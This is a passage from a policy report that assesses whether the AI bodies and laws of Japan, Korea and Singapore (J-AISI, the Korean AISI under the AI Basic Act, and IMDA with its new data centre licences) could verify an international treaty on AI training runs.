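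Faisal also reports details that the other accounts omit. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and individuals could face up to a year in prison. False reports would also carry a penalty, and the government could name companies that ignored its recommendations or orders. J-AISI would assess AI systems' performance and judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate.

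These details are plausible, because a government that can demand reports will sometimes want to check them, and a penalty for false reports is hard to apply if officials can never look at the records. But one article is not enough evidence to conclude that the bill includes a power of entry.

Even if Faisal is right, the power would not meet the criterion of entry without suspicion, because officials would be entering on the belief that a company's safeguards were inadequate. Parliament would have to widen the power to cover routine inspections.

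J-AISI's role in an inspection is also uncertain. Faisal describes the institute assessing the technology and "authorities" carrying out inspections. An institute can assess a model from its own offices if the developer provides access, and nothing in Faisal's account suggests that J-AISI's staff would have the right to enter a building.

### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from six developers: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and the Japanese arms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. 日本時事新聞's summary of the requests from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions gives some idea of how those three companies might respond to a treaty.

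Anthropic went furthest in accepting regulation. It told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight only for developers of the most advanced models. It would accept binding duties to report serious incidents and to produce a risk report every six months. It also wanted every country to recognize each model evaluation and report, and asked Japan to accept reports under the Hiroshima process as fulfilling the legal duty.

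Six-monthly risk reports from each frontier developer would come about as often as treaty declarations. The reports would describe dangers and precautions, whereas treaty declarations would give the size of training runs and the location of chips. Anthropic's wish for a single report is also a reason to adopt an international format, which a treaty organisation could supply.

Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to be limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to all companies, regardless of their size, their home country or whether they publish their models' weights.

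Google's position on timing would be hard to reconcile with most proposals for a treaty on training. If a developer declares a training run only after release, inspectors can no longer observe it. Google was responding to a domestic safety bill rather than a treaty, so it might accept earlier reporting under an agreement that also bound its competitors. But Japanese legislators would still have to expect resistance to earlier reporting.

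SB Intuitions, an AI company in the SoftBank group, was worried about trade secrets and asked the government to demand only necessary information. It also argued that if services run from abroad escaped the law, the burden would fall unfairly on companies operating in Japan. A treaty could address this unfairness better than a national law, because other governments would impose the same duties on their own companies.

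The working group accepted much of what the companies wanted. Its outline calls for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets, no duplicate filings and coverage of foreign services. The commitment to protect trade secrets would also be useful in a law implementing a treaty, but the request for minimal reporting would not, because a national authority needs enough detail to check figures against each other.

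### Staff and money

In April 2026 J-AISI had 31 people, some of whom also held posts at organisations such as IPA and the research institute RIKEN. The Cabinet Office compared this with more than 200 people at the British institute, about 90 of them specialists, and called Japan's staff and budget far smaller than those of Britain and the United States. But by the office's own figures, which date from 2024, the American centre was closer to J-AISI in size, with about 30 people and a target of 80. A small institute can evidently do advanced testing if it has good access to models and money for outside help.

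J-AISI has had neither for most of its existence. The Cabinet Office's comparison lists its budget as 380 million yen, from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times as much. This includes money for evaluation methods, a dedicated test environment, computing resources and research on the safety of robots that work with people. None of the listed projects concerns declarations or inspections.

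The government also plans to increase J-AISI's staff to 60 in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and to 100 by fiscal 2028. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a larger goal of 200, to match Britain, but the Cabinet Office's roadmap stops at 100.

Some of the new staff will come from other parts of the government. In spring 2026 the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to second 13 officials for one or two years. It wanted five to work on guidelines, data quality and certification for sectors such as health care and finance, three on security, three on running the organisation and one on relations with foreign institutes. The thirteenth would survey how people use AI, including improper development and use.

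That final post is the only one of the 13 that resembles the work of a national authority, and a survey still falls well short of checking a register of data centres. Secondments also have a drawback for treaty work, because when an official leaves after two years, a successor has to learn about each company's sites and past filings again. But officials from the police or the economy ministry might have experience of regulating companies, which J-AISI's researchers are less likely to have.

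Pay is another obstacle. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自民党), in *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), proposed letting J-AISI pay specialists more than civil servants earn and giving it stable annual grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. Supplementary budgets can fund a test environment, but a permanent inspection team needs salaries that do not depend on a new supplementary budget each year.

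The Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI had initially lacked the people and facilities for research on technical evaluation, and so had been unable to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. Nor had it examined models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The institute produced guides for companies and published work that others had done. The National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making Japanese-language models safer, which J-AISI supplied to other countries in its own name. J-AISI also published a tool, built by NEC and other contractors, that automatically checks whether an AI produces harmful output.

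This verdict comes from a paper that argues for more staff and money, which is a reason to emphasize the weaknesses. But the examples are specific, and the Cabinet Office leads the council that oversees the institute. By November the working group was describing J-AISI as a body that carries out safety evaluations of AI models. The new money may already have made a difference, or the group may have used the word "evaluation" more loosely. The roadmap schedules the construction of a test environment first, then the evaluations, including tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

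For a treaty, Japan could draw on its national laboratories to make up part of the shortfall, since they have knowledge of AI safety that J-AISI lacks. The Cabinet Office complained that the institute had not been able to direct the laboratories' work and had only used the results. A national authority would need firmer arrangements, because the experts would have to be available when international inspectors needed them.

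### Independence from companies

Akiko Murakami, J-AISI's director since 2024, became group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo in 2025 and was still listed in both roles in July 2026. The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a public third-party body that examines AI from a neutral standpoint.

The director's dual role at J-AISI and Sompo does not currently fail the independence criterion, because Sompo is not a frontier developer. It would become more of a problem if J-AISI handled declarations, because the director would see confidential information about AI developers' training runs and data centres, and Sompo, as an insurer, may buy services from those developers or sell them insurance. Appointing a full-time director, or setting strict rules on which files the director may see, would solve this fairly easily.

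J-AISI also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 to share information about model evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks for measuring risks, and exchange views on future technology. The description of the memorandum mentions no payment to J-AISI and no right for Anthropic to approve its findings, so it is compatible with the criterion. The plan is for J-AISI to test new products from companies that have signed such agreements. These tests would be useful practice, but they depend on the companies' consent.

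Companies have more influence over the methods. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to evaluate AI with safety benchmarks that the government and industry create together. Industry knows a lot about how models fail, so its help will probably improve the tests. But if the same tests were later used to decide whether a company had to stop a training run, developers would have helped write the standard for their own models. J-AISI would therefore need the power to decide which tests to use and what score counts as a pass.

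The government has a less visible conflict of interest. In a set of instructions in December 2025, Takaichi told the economy minister to help strengthen J-AISI and to work with willing companies on a Japanese general-purpose foundation model for robots. The economy ministry is one of the two bodies that supervise the institute. If the institute became the national authority, its officials might have to question a declaration from a developer that the ministry was backing.

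Adding the Cabinet Office as a supervisor would only partly help. It would bring J-AISI closer to the centre of government and might give it steadier funding, but the Cabinet Office also runs the policy of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. On the day of the memorandum, Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive, thanked the company for cooperating with J-AISI and said she hoped for further investment in Japan. A government can want both investment and honest declarations, but different officials should be responsible for attracting the investment and checking the declarations.

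### Which developers and data centres the law would reach

The planned amendment would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their services. Jiji Press reported that its drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and Faisal adds Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The working group considered it natural to include such companies but was less sure how to enforce the law against one with no assets or staff in Japan. Its members also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

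Like a consumer safety law, the planned change to the AI Act would cover a model trained in Texas if enough people in Japan used it. Under a treaty, however, the American authority would normally be responsible for that training run, and Japan's authority would be responsible for the training runs and chips in Japan.

The bill would probably miss many of these because its duties would fall on companies that provide AI services to users. A cloud company such as Sakura Internet, whose president sits on the government's AI strategy panel, could rent out computing power for training without providing a high-performance AI service. A developer could also train a model in Japan and keep it for internal use. The November outline concentrates on service, but the final bill may go further, since the working group had planned to discuss whether to regulate research, development or service.

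Japan has several developers that might come under a treaty, including NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions. How many of them would have to file declarations depends on the training compute threshold, and Japan has not adopted one. Officials showed the working group the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act (10^25 operations) and California's law (10^26). One member thought that the computation needed for a powerful model would fall, and that Japan should therefore also classify models by measuring their abilities.

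A test of a model's abilities makes sense for a law about services, because a provider can run it before release. But a company cannot use it to decide whether to declare a training run in advance, because the model does not exist yet. For a treaty, Japan would also need a compute threshold and a requirement that data centre operators report the chips that make such runs possible.

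## Korea: investigation powers under the AI Basic Act and the AI Safety Institute

Under the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, Korea has a training compute threshold, which Japan lacks, and officials can enter an AI company's offices. The Act gives the powers over companies to the science ministry, MSIT, and leaves research and testing to the Korean AISI. But MSIT can enter offices only after a complaint or a suspected violation, and it has promised to investigate only in exceptional cases during the law's first year.

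### The institute's place in the law

The Korean AISI opened a month before the National Assembly passed the law, according to Town, in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The Act then gave the institute a statutory basis, which J-AISI still lacks. Article 12 is headed "AI Safety Institute" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents list (2026). According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), an article-by-article review by the US think tank ITIF, Article 12 places the institute under MSIT and tasks it with analysing risks, developing standards and technology for safety evaluation, and cooperating internationally.

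The last of these tasks would be useful under a treaty because it gives the institute a legal basis for working with the technical staff of an international organisation. None of the three tasks gives the institute authority over companies, so a developer that turned away its researchers would not violate Article 12.

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) hosts the institute. The byline of a March 2025 article in the journal of KISO (2025), a self-regulatory body for Korean internet companies, describes Choi Min-seok as an office head at ETRI's AI Safety Institute. As with J-AISI and IPA, a ministry that wanted to give the institute formal duties might have to arrange this with ETRI.

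The institute's experts do have some contact with companies. According to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026), they help staff a help desk, opened on the day the Act took effect, that answers businesses' questions about how to comply. This work prepares them well to explain a declaration form, but an adviser depends on what the company chooses to disclose. It is uncertain whether the institute has enough permanent staff to check declarations and send escorts at two days' notice.

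### Safety duties for the largest models

Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. For example, it defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as energy, drinking water, medical devices and loan decisions (CSET translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). A developer still training a model has not yet put it to any of these uses.

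Article 32 is more relevant to a treaty because it applies to AI systems based on the computation used to train them. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets it at 10^26 cumulative operations and cites the same figure in American rules.

The final decree kept the figure of 10^26 operations, but the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. If a system must meet all of them, a company could exceed that figure and still argue that its model was no longer state of the art. A treaty would need a threshold that rules out this argument.

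In September 2025 MSIT said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the standard, though it expected some soon, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Some proposals set far lower thresholds than Korea's. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, companies would report runs above 10^22 operations, so Korea would have to lower its threshold by a factor of 10,000. The government could do this without a vote in the Assembly because the threshold is set by decree.

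Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must also document the results and submit them to MSIT, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains. This requirement is the closest thing in Korean AI law to a treaty declaration, because companies must report even when they are not suspected of a violation.

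But these reports, like the risk reports that Anthropic would accept in Japan, describe how a company manages risk, so MSIT could not use them to check a register of data centres.

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the compute threshold. It argues that computation is a poor guide to danger because some kinds of powerful model need less of it, and because developers can greatly increase a model's impact through cheap fine-tuning. It wants the Korean AISI to test models after release, track failures and publish the findings. This would strengthen the institute but remove the part of the Act that a treaty on training could most easily build on. Tests after release, like the ability tests suggested in Japan, would come too late for a treaty under which developers declare training runs before starting them. ITIF's point about fine-tuning is harder to answer, since a treaty that counted only large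 runs could also miss fine-tuning.

### Representatives of foreign companies

Under Article 36, some foreign AI companies with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative. According to the International Trade Administration, a company has to do so if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
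- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year
- a past fine for disobeying an MSIT order to stop or correct a violation

The representative submits the foreign company's safety results under Article 32, asks MSIT to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's safety measures. If the company does not appoint a representative, MSIT can fine it.

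The representative gives a national authority someone in Korea who has a duty to answer its inquiries. But the representative may be a law firm, as Asia Economy reported, and a lawyer in Seoul cannot give inspectors access to a data centre in Texas or vouch for its logs. Korea has already had this problem with its privacy law. Foreign companies named unrelated third parties as their agents, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance, and the Assembly then required companies with a Korean business unit to name that unit.

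The thresholds also measure commercial size. A well-funded laboratory with no released product, little revenue and no Korean users could train a very large model without having to appoint a representative. A treaty would have to rely on the laboratory's home government to declare the training run.

### What Article 40 allows

MSIT added Article 40, which gives it the power to investigate, to the bill on the day of a subcommittee meeting in November 2024, and lawmakers passed it without much discussion, according to the newspaper Asia Economy. The ministry told them that it needed the power for problems such as deepfake crimes. Officials usually learn of deepfakes from complaints, so it made sense to design an investigation power that starts with a complaint.

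According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the minister may investigate after learning of an actual or suspected violation, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The violation must concern particular duties under the Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists as the labelling of AI-generated content, the safety measures and reports for models above the compute threshold, and the standards for high-impact AI.

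Once MSIT has grounds to act, its officials can enter a company's offices, examine its ledgers and documents, and compel it to submit data. The right to examine documents does not necessarily include a right to copy them, but MSIT could probably get copies of most of what it needed by demanding data. Chip counts and server logs might be harder to obtain, because a company could argue that they were irrelevant to the suspected violation.

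The draft decree added two exceptions, which let MSIT decline to investigate if it already has enough evidence or if someone has complained for an improper purpose, such as personal gain or obstructing officials. In its September 2025 briefing, the ministry said it would judge both using the standards in Korea's existing laws on administrative investigations and civil petitions. Neither exception would cause much trouble for a treaty, because the ministry could still choose to investigate.

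The bigger obstacle is that MSIT must suspect a violation before it can investigate. Suppose a treaty organisation picked a declared data centre near Seoul at random and gave 48 hours' notice. Nobody would have complained about the site, its declaration would look correct, and MSIT would have no suspected violation to cite. The operator could refuse to admit the officials and would have the stronger legal argument.

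MSIT might try to treat the organisation's choice of site as a "report" under Article 40. This reading would be strained, since the report has to concern a violation and choosing a site at random involves no allegation of one. It would also turn every routine inspection into an accusation, which would make companies more hostile to the visits. The Act contains no duty to register chips or announce training runs, so even a false entry in a treaty register would not by itself be a violation that MSIT could investigate. The Assembly would have to create those duties as well as a right of entry to check compliance.

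Article 40 is better suited to a challenge inspection. If a foreign government gave MSIT evidence that a Korean developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and hidden its safety results, MSIT would have a suspected violation of Article 32 and could enter the developer's offices. Foreign inspectors would still need a separate right to accompany the officials.

Two other parts of Korean law come closer to routine checks. Article 38 requires the government to survey the AI industry regularly. Under the draft decree, these surveys would cover companies' facilities, revenue and staff, and could include fieldwork. The government does not need to suspect a violation to conduct a survey, but the Act sets no fine for companies that don't answer.

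The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's privacy regulator, also planned in 2025 to carry out preliminary on-site inspections of AI services such as agents. These visits concern personal data, so the commission could not use them to count chips. But they suggest that Korean officials and companies would be somewhat familiar with inspections made without an accusation.

### Orders and fines

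If an investigation confirms a violation, MSIT can order the company to stop or correct it. Shin & Kim trace this power to Article 40(3). A company that disobeys can face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The same maximum applies to companies that don't tell users they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, or that don't appoint a required representative.

It is less certain whether MSIT can fine a company just for refusing an inspection. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the American law firm Cooley, lists refusal as grounds for a fine, but ITIF and the Future of Privacy Forum list only the three grounds above. ITIF's list is more likely to be right because ITIF went through the Act article by article. If it is right, MSIT would have to respond to a refusal with a corrective order, if it could issue one at all, and could fine the company only after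 it ignored the order. Japan's planned penalties would cause the same delay.

A $20,000 fine is also too small to matter much to a developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The Japanese bill would allow fines about 30 times as large, if Faisal's account is correct. A Korean company might still obey an MSIT order to protect its reputation or its chances of a government contract, but a law implementing a treaty would need a penalty large enough to deter large developers.

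The Act is stricter about leaks of company information. Under Article 42, anyone who discloses a company's confidential information obtained through duties under the Act faces up to three years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 30 million won. This protection resembles the OPCW's sample clauses, and Korea could extend it to declarations with little change.

### Whether MSIT could entrust treaty work to the institute

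Article 39 allows MSIT to delegate its authority and entrust tasks to other organisations. According to ITIF, the draft decree would let the ministry entrust public institutions or associations with tasks such as supporting projects that combine AI with other industries, helping companies use data centres, compiling industry statistics and running expert committees. These are mostly promotional or administrative, and ITIF does not mention investigations among them.

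Article 41 treats people who carry out entrusted tasks as public officials for the purpose of criminal penalties. An ETRI researcher who took a bribe while doing such work could be prosecuted as an official. This would reassure a company asked to share secrets with the institute. But Article 41 gives the researcher none of an official's powers.

Some treaty work would need no entrustment. The institute can already develop tests for models and discuss methods with foreign experts, because Article 12 gives it those tasks. MSIT could also ask its advice on whether a developer's estimate of training computation was plausible.

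Reviewing the safety reports that companies submit under Article 32 would be a larger step. MSIT already receives these reports, and the government could probably delegate their review by naming the institute or ETRI in the decree. It can amend the decree fairly quickly. According to Shin & Kim, changes that MSIT published in May 2026, mainly about public procurement and support for people with poor access to AI, were due to take effect two months later.

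The institute's authority to enter a company's premises is more doubtful. The Future of Privacy Forum describes "authorized officials" examining the records, and a company could reasonably object if an institute employee arrived instead. MSIT would be safer sending its own officials and having the institute's experts advise them, preferably with an explicit rule allowing the experts to accompany them.

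The ministry could not use Article 39 for routine inspections, because a ministry can entrust only the tasks it has, and MSIT has no task of collecting chip registers, checking declarations of planned runs or visiting sites that are not under suspicion. The Assembly would first have to give MSIT those duties, as it has done for other ministries under Korea's chemical and nuclear treaties. If it added them to the AI Basic Act, MSIT could share the work with the institute under Articles 39 and 41, provided the new duties were among those it could entrust.

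### The grace period and industry's objections

Companies began objecting to Article 40 well before it took effect. At a meeting with MSIT in April 2025, start-ups said a malicious complaint could force them to divert staff they could not spare, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. One representative said the process alone could destroy a start-up. The ministry said the decree would include exceptions, but participants wanted to know the criteria, since officials might otherwise interpret the exceptions as they liked.

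In December 2025 the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies worldwide, asked MSIT to investigate only on reasonable grounds, rather than on a mere complaint, and to get court approval before an on-site inspection. It also wanted the revenue test for foreign companies to count only sales in Korea. ITIF asked for limits on the data officials could request and stronger confidentiality rules.

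Court approval would be compatible with a treaty, as the warrant procedure in the OPCW's sample clauses shows. But a requirement of reasonable grounds would rule out routine inspections if legislators also applied it to treaty visits.

The start-ups' objection to Article 40 applies less strongly to a treaty. Under the Act, a complaint from a rival or an angry customer can start an investigation of a very small company. Under a treaty, routine inspectors would choose from declared sites above a threshold, which few start-ups would own, and a competitor's complaint would not affect their choice.

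MSIT's main concession was a grace period of at least one year. In September 2025 it planned to suspend only fines, so it could still have investigated and issued corrective orders. The next month, Asia Economy reported, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary audit that the ministry was also considering a grace period for investigations of start-ups. One lawmaker wanted start-ups to have three years.

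The ministry went further before the Act took effect, saying on 21 January 2026 that it would investigate only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The International Trade Administration describes this policy as a general deferral of investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious social harm.

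The minimum period ends on 22 January 2027. *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance* (Chung, 2026) calls it a one-year grace period, but the period is "at least" one year, so MSIT can extend it. The deferral is ministry policy, so MSIT could also start investigating without a new law. However, its officials would have had little practice entering AI companies' offices, so the ministry would need time to train the people who escort foreign inspectors.

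*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the resulting framework "largely an empty shell" and predicts that meaningful oversight will come from privacy law instead. The description fits 2026, when most companies have had little to fear, but it understates Korea's readiness for a treaty, because the threshold, the duty to report and the right of entry will remain in the statute when the grace period ends.

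### The bills of 2026

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. On 7 August, two were open for public comment and seven were with the science and communications committee.

The bill of 3 August is the most relevant to a treaty. Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced it with other members. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the Act has only general rules for high-impact AI and no separate system for dangerous models or the cyber threats they create.

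Designation would give the government a list of dangerous models and a reason to supervise their developers. That would be a useful start, particularly if it allowed regular checks on designated models even when no violation is suspected. But the government can only designate a model it knows about, and it may not learn of the model until the training run is over. The bill would also need rules for data centres before MSIT could verify that a company had declared every run.

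Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. Other proposals would require security reviews before public bodies use AI, extend the high-impact category to systems that assign work to employees, and relax labelling for minor edits such as colour correction, but none of these proposals would help an inspector count chips.

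MSIT has also opened a formal review of the Act with industry, academics and civil society, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*. Companies could use the review to seek a weaker Article 40. The government could also propose a treaty clause through it, but would have little reason to before a treaty text exists.

### Independence from the ministry and from companies

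The Korean AISI is not independent of MSIT. The science minister is responsible for both enforcing the Act and running the institute, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains. This does not disqualify the institute as a treaty authority, since a national authority represents its government anyway. It is even an advantage, because one minister could order the ministry's officials and the institute's experts to work together.

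MSIT's other responsibilities are more worrying. The same Act gives it the job of promoting the AI industry, and Article 25 allows the government to help pay for AI data centres. The ministry also leads the plan for a National AI Computing Center. According to ITIF, the government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026. When MSIT published the draft decree, it said it had focused on "promoting rather than regulating", and Bae said the decree would help make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

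Under a treaty, MSIT officials would therefore inspect data centres that their own ministry had helped to build. They might hesitate to question a declaration from a company central to the national plan. Putting funding and inspection in separate divisions would reduce this risk, as would a duty to report annually to the Assembly, like the one in Britain's chemical weapons law.

No company appears to have a vote over MSIT's enforcement decisions, so Korea probably passes the independence criterion for now. That could change, because the draft decree allows MSIT to entrust certain tasks to associations as well as public institutions. MSIT runs its help desk through the Korea Software Industry Association. An industry association can reasonably answer its members' questions about labels, but it should not receive their declarations or decide which of them look suspicious, because the companies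 under review would then be supervising themselves.

### Reach over developers and data centres

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It therefore covers an American developer with a popular chatbot in Seoul, and a Korean developer that trains its model in a rented data centre overseas and sells the service at home. The Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, so MSIT could not check a military training run even if a treaty covered it.

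The Act's coverage is weaker for companies that do not offer AI to anyone. Its duties fall on businesses that develop and provide AI, and on businesses that use it in their products or services. A company that trained a model in Korea and kept it for internal research might argue that it provided nothing. A data centre operator that only rented out chips could make a similar argument, although the Act's definition of AI technology includes hardware.

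Korea could fix this with a duty on anyone who owns or operates a large cluster, whatever the customer does with it. Article 25 already gives the government a role in AI data centres, but only to support their construction. A company that accepts public money for a new site could agree to report its chips as a condition of the grant, which would give MSIT some early practice. Operators that built with their own money would have no such obligation until the Assembly created one.

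## Singapore: the AI Verify Foundation, the AI Safety Institute and IMDA

Korea's AI Basic Act sets duties for developers of very large models but requires no register of data centres. Singapore has mostly dealt with AI developers through voluntary tests and guidance, but in October 2026 its parliament passed a law that requires a licence for any data centre above a certain size. IMDA will issue the licences and is the only one of Singapore's three AI bodies that could realistically serve as a national authority. The AI Verify Foundation and the Singapore AI Safety Institute could give it technical help.

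### The AI Verify Foundation

The foundation, IMDA's not-for-profit subsidiary, began with seven premier members: IMDA, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investment company Temasek. According to Microsoft's copy of the launch announcement, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, these members are responsible for setting the strategic direction of AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit. The announcement names no directors and gives no budget or staff numbers.

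A company can use AI Verify to test an AI system against principles such as fairness and robustness. The toolkit runs on the company's own computers, and the company decides whether to show anyone the results.

No statute appears to give the foundation power over companies, and being IMDA's subsidiary does not give it IMDA's powers. At the launch, the government did not intend to introduce general AI regulation. It described its work on testing tools and standards as groundwork for effective rules later.

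### The institute at the Digital Trust Centre

According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA develops policy and leads the institute's relations with foreign institutes and governments, while the Digital Trust Centre, which is part of a university, does the technical work with IMDA's help.

The centre has a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funding body. The grant began on 1 October 2022, before the government made the centre its AI safety institute in 2024. It also pays for other work, such as training 100 researchers and helping companies develop products, so its size is a poor measure of how much Singapore spends on AI safety testing.

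The institute concentrates on testing whether AI works safely in different languages and cultures, and on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It translated safety benchmarks with J-AISI, and with the Canadian institute, it studied whether models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. With the Korean AISI, it tested whether agents leak data during routine work. The agent tests would be better preparation for a treaty on advanced models, but the language tests can reveal safeguards that fail outside English.

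Other research at the university might also help with verification. The Digital Trust Centre lists among its partners a five-year joint laboratory between the university and the payments company Ant International. The laboratory works on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to show that a training run had stayed below a limit without handing over its code.

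Like the foundation, the institute appears to have no legal power over developers. It would also struggle to keep a permanent inspection team because its researchers include doctoral students, who usually leave after graduating.

### What IMDA can demand under its founding Act

IMDA is a statutory board, a government body with its own legal personality. Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, a commentary on the founding Act, says that IMDA's functions include regulating telecommunications and media and representing Singapore internationally. IMDA must also perform any functions that another Act gives it, so Parliament could assign it treaty duties in a separate law without amending the founding Act.

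According to Legal Wires, IMDA's founding Act lets its inspecting officers demand documents, question people and inspect premises. A magistrate can issue a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds for suspicion. Anyone who refuses to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$10,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. Knowingly giving false information carries the same penalties.

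But officers can use these powers only to investigate an offence or violation under the Act. The *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2016) describes its regulatory purpose as "competition and consumer protection in the media industry". Training a large model does not break a media competition rule, so IMDA could not rely on this Act to inspect a developer's servers.

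Parliament amended the Act in May 2026, but for other reasons. Tan (2026), in *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading*, said the main aim was to align media regulation with telecommunications regulation. One change requires companies to get IMDA's approval for major acquisitions in regulated media businesses, according to The Online Citizen's *Tan Kiat How defends IMDA Bill as Andre Low warns of impact* (2026). IMDA also regulates telecommunications companies, but this power would probably let it question a company only about its network, not about a model the company had trained.

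### The new data centre licences

The Digital Infrastructure Bill comes closer to what a treaty would need. The government opened a public consultation on the draft on 1 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MDDI and IMDA consult on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026). Parliament passed the bill on 7 October, which suggests that Singapore can legislate quickly when the government has a draft ready.

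*New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry (MDDI), sets out who needs a licence. The data centre thresholds refer to "critical IT load", roughly the power available to the computing equipment.

| Who needs a licence | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of data centres that house other companies' equipment or provide cloud services | 10 megawatts | Manage security risks, plan for disasters and report specified incidents |
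| Cloud providers | Average of S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore over three years | The same |
| All data centre operators | 3 megawatts | Meet energy-efficiency requirements |

Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres will need the stricter type of licence. IMDA will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. A fine of that size might influence a large cloud company, unlike Korea's maximum of about $20,000. The ministry has promised existing data centres time to adapt, so IMDA will not be able to enforce every duty at once.

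The 3-megawatt threshold is low enough to be useful for some treaties. At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a site of that size could power about 3,000 H100s, which would take just over a year to perform 10^26 operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A developer using H100s therefore could not complete such a run within a year at any single site too small to need a licence, though it might with more efficient chips or by splitting the run between several sites. But Singapore's threshold is nearly 200 times as high as the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

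The government designed the law to prevent outages and save energy. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data centre caused 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions to fail. If a similar failure interrupted a training run, the operator might have to report the failure but would not have to mention the run.

IMDA also would not learn from a licence which chips are in the building. In a co-location data centre, tenants install their own equipment. The operator knows how much power each tenant uses but may not know exactly what the machines are or what they are doing. A law implementing a treaty would have to require reports from the tenants too.

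The 10-megawatt licence excludes data centres that a company uses only for internal purposes. A developer that trained models in its own building for its own use could avoid the duty to report incidents. It would apparently still need the energy licence, so IMDA would at least know the site existed.

It is unclear whether IMDA's officials will have a right of routine entry, because the ministry's statement mentions incident reports but not inspections. The law may well include a way to check licensees' figures, since energy rules are hard to enforce without one. But officials who entered to check cooling or energy use would have no obvious authority to examine a tenant's training records.

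IMDA might be able to collect some chip reports without another law. Land and power are scarce in Singapore, so the government holds application rounds for new data centre capacity. Under the new law, IMDA can turn successful applicants' strategic, economic and green energy commitments into enforceable licence conditions. In a future round, the government could favour applicants that promise to report their AI chips. These reports wouldn't cover existing data centres, but would give IMDA some practice in checking chip reports.

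### The tester accreditation programme

In May 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced a programme to accredit private companies that test AI. On 14 October, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

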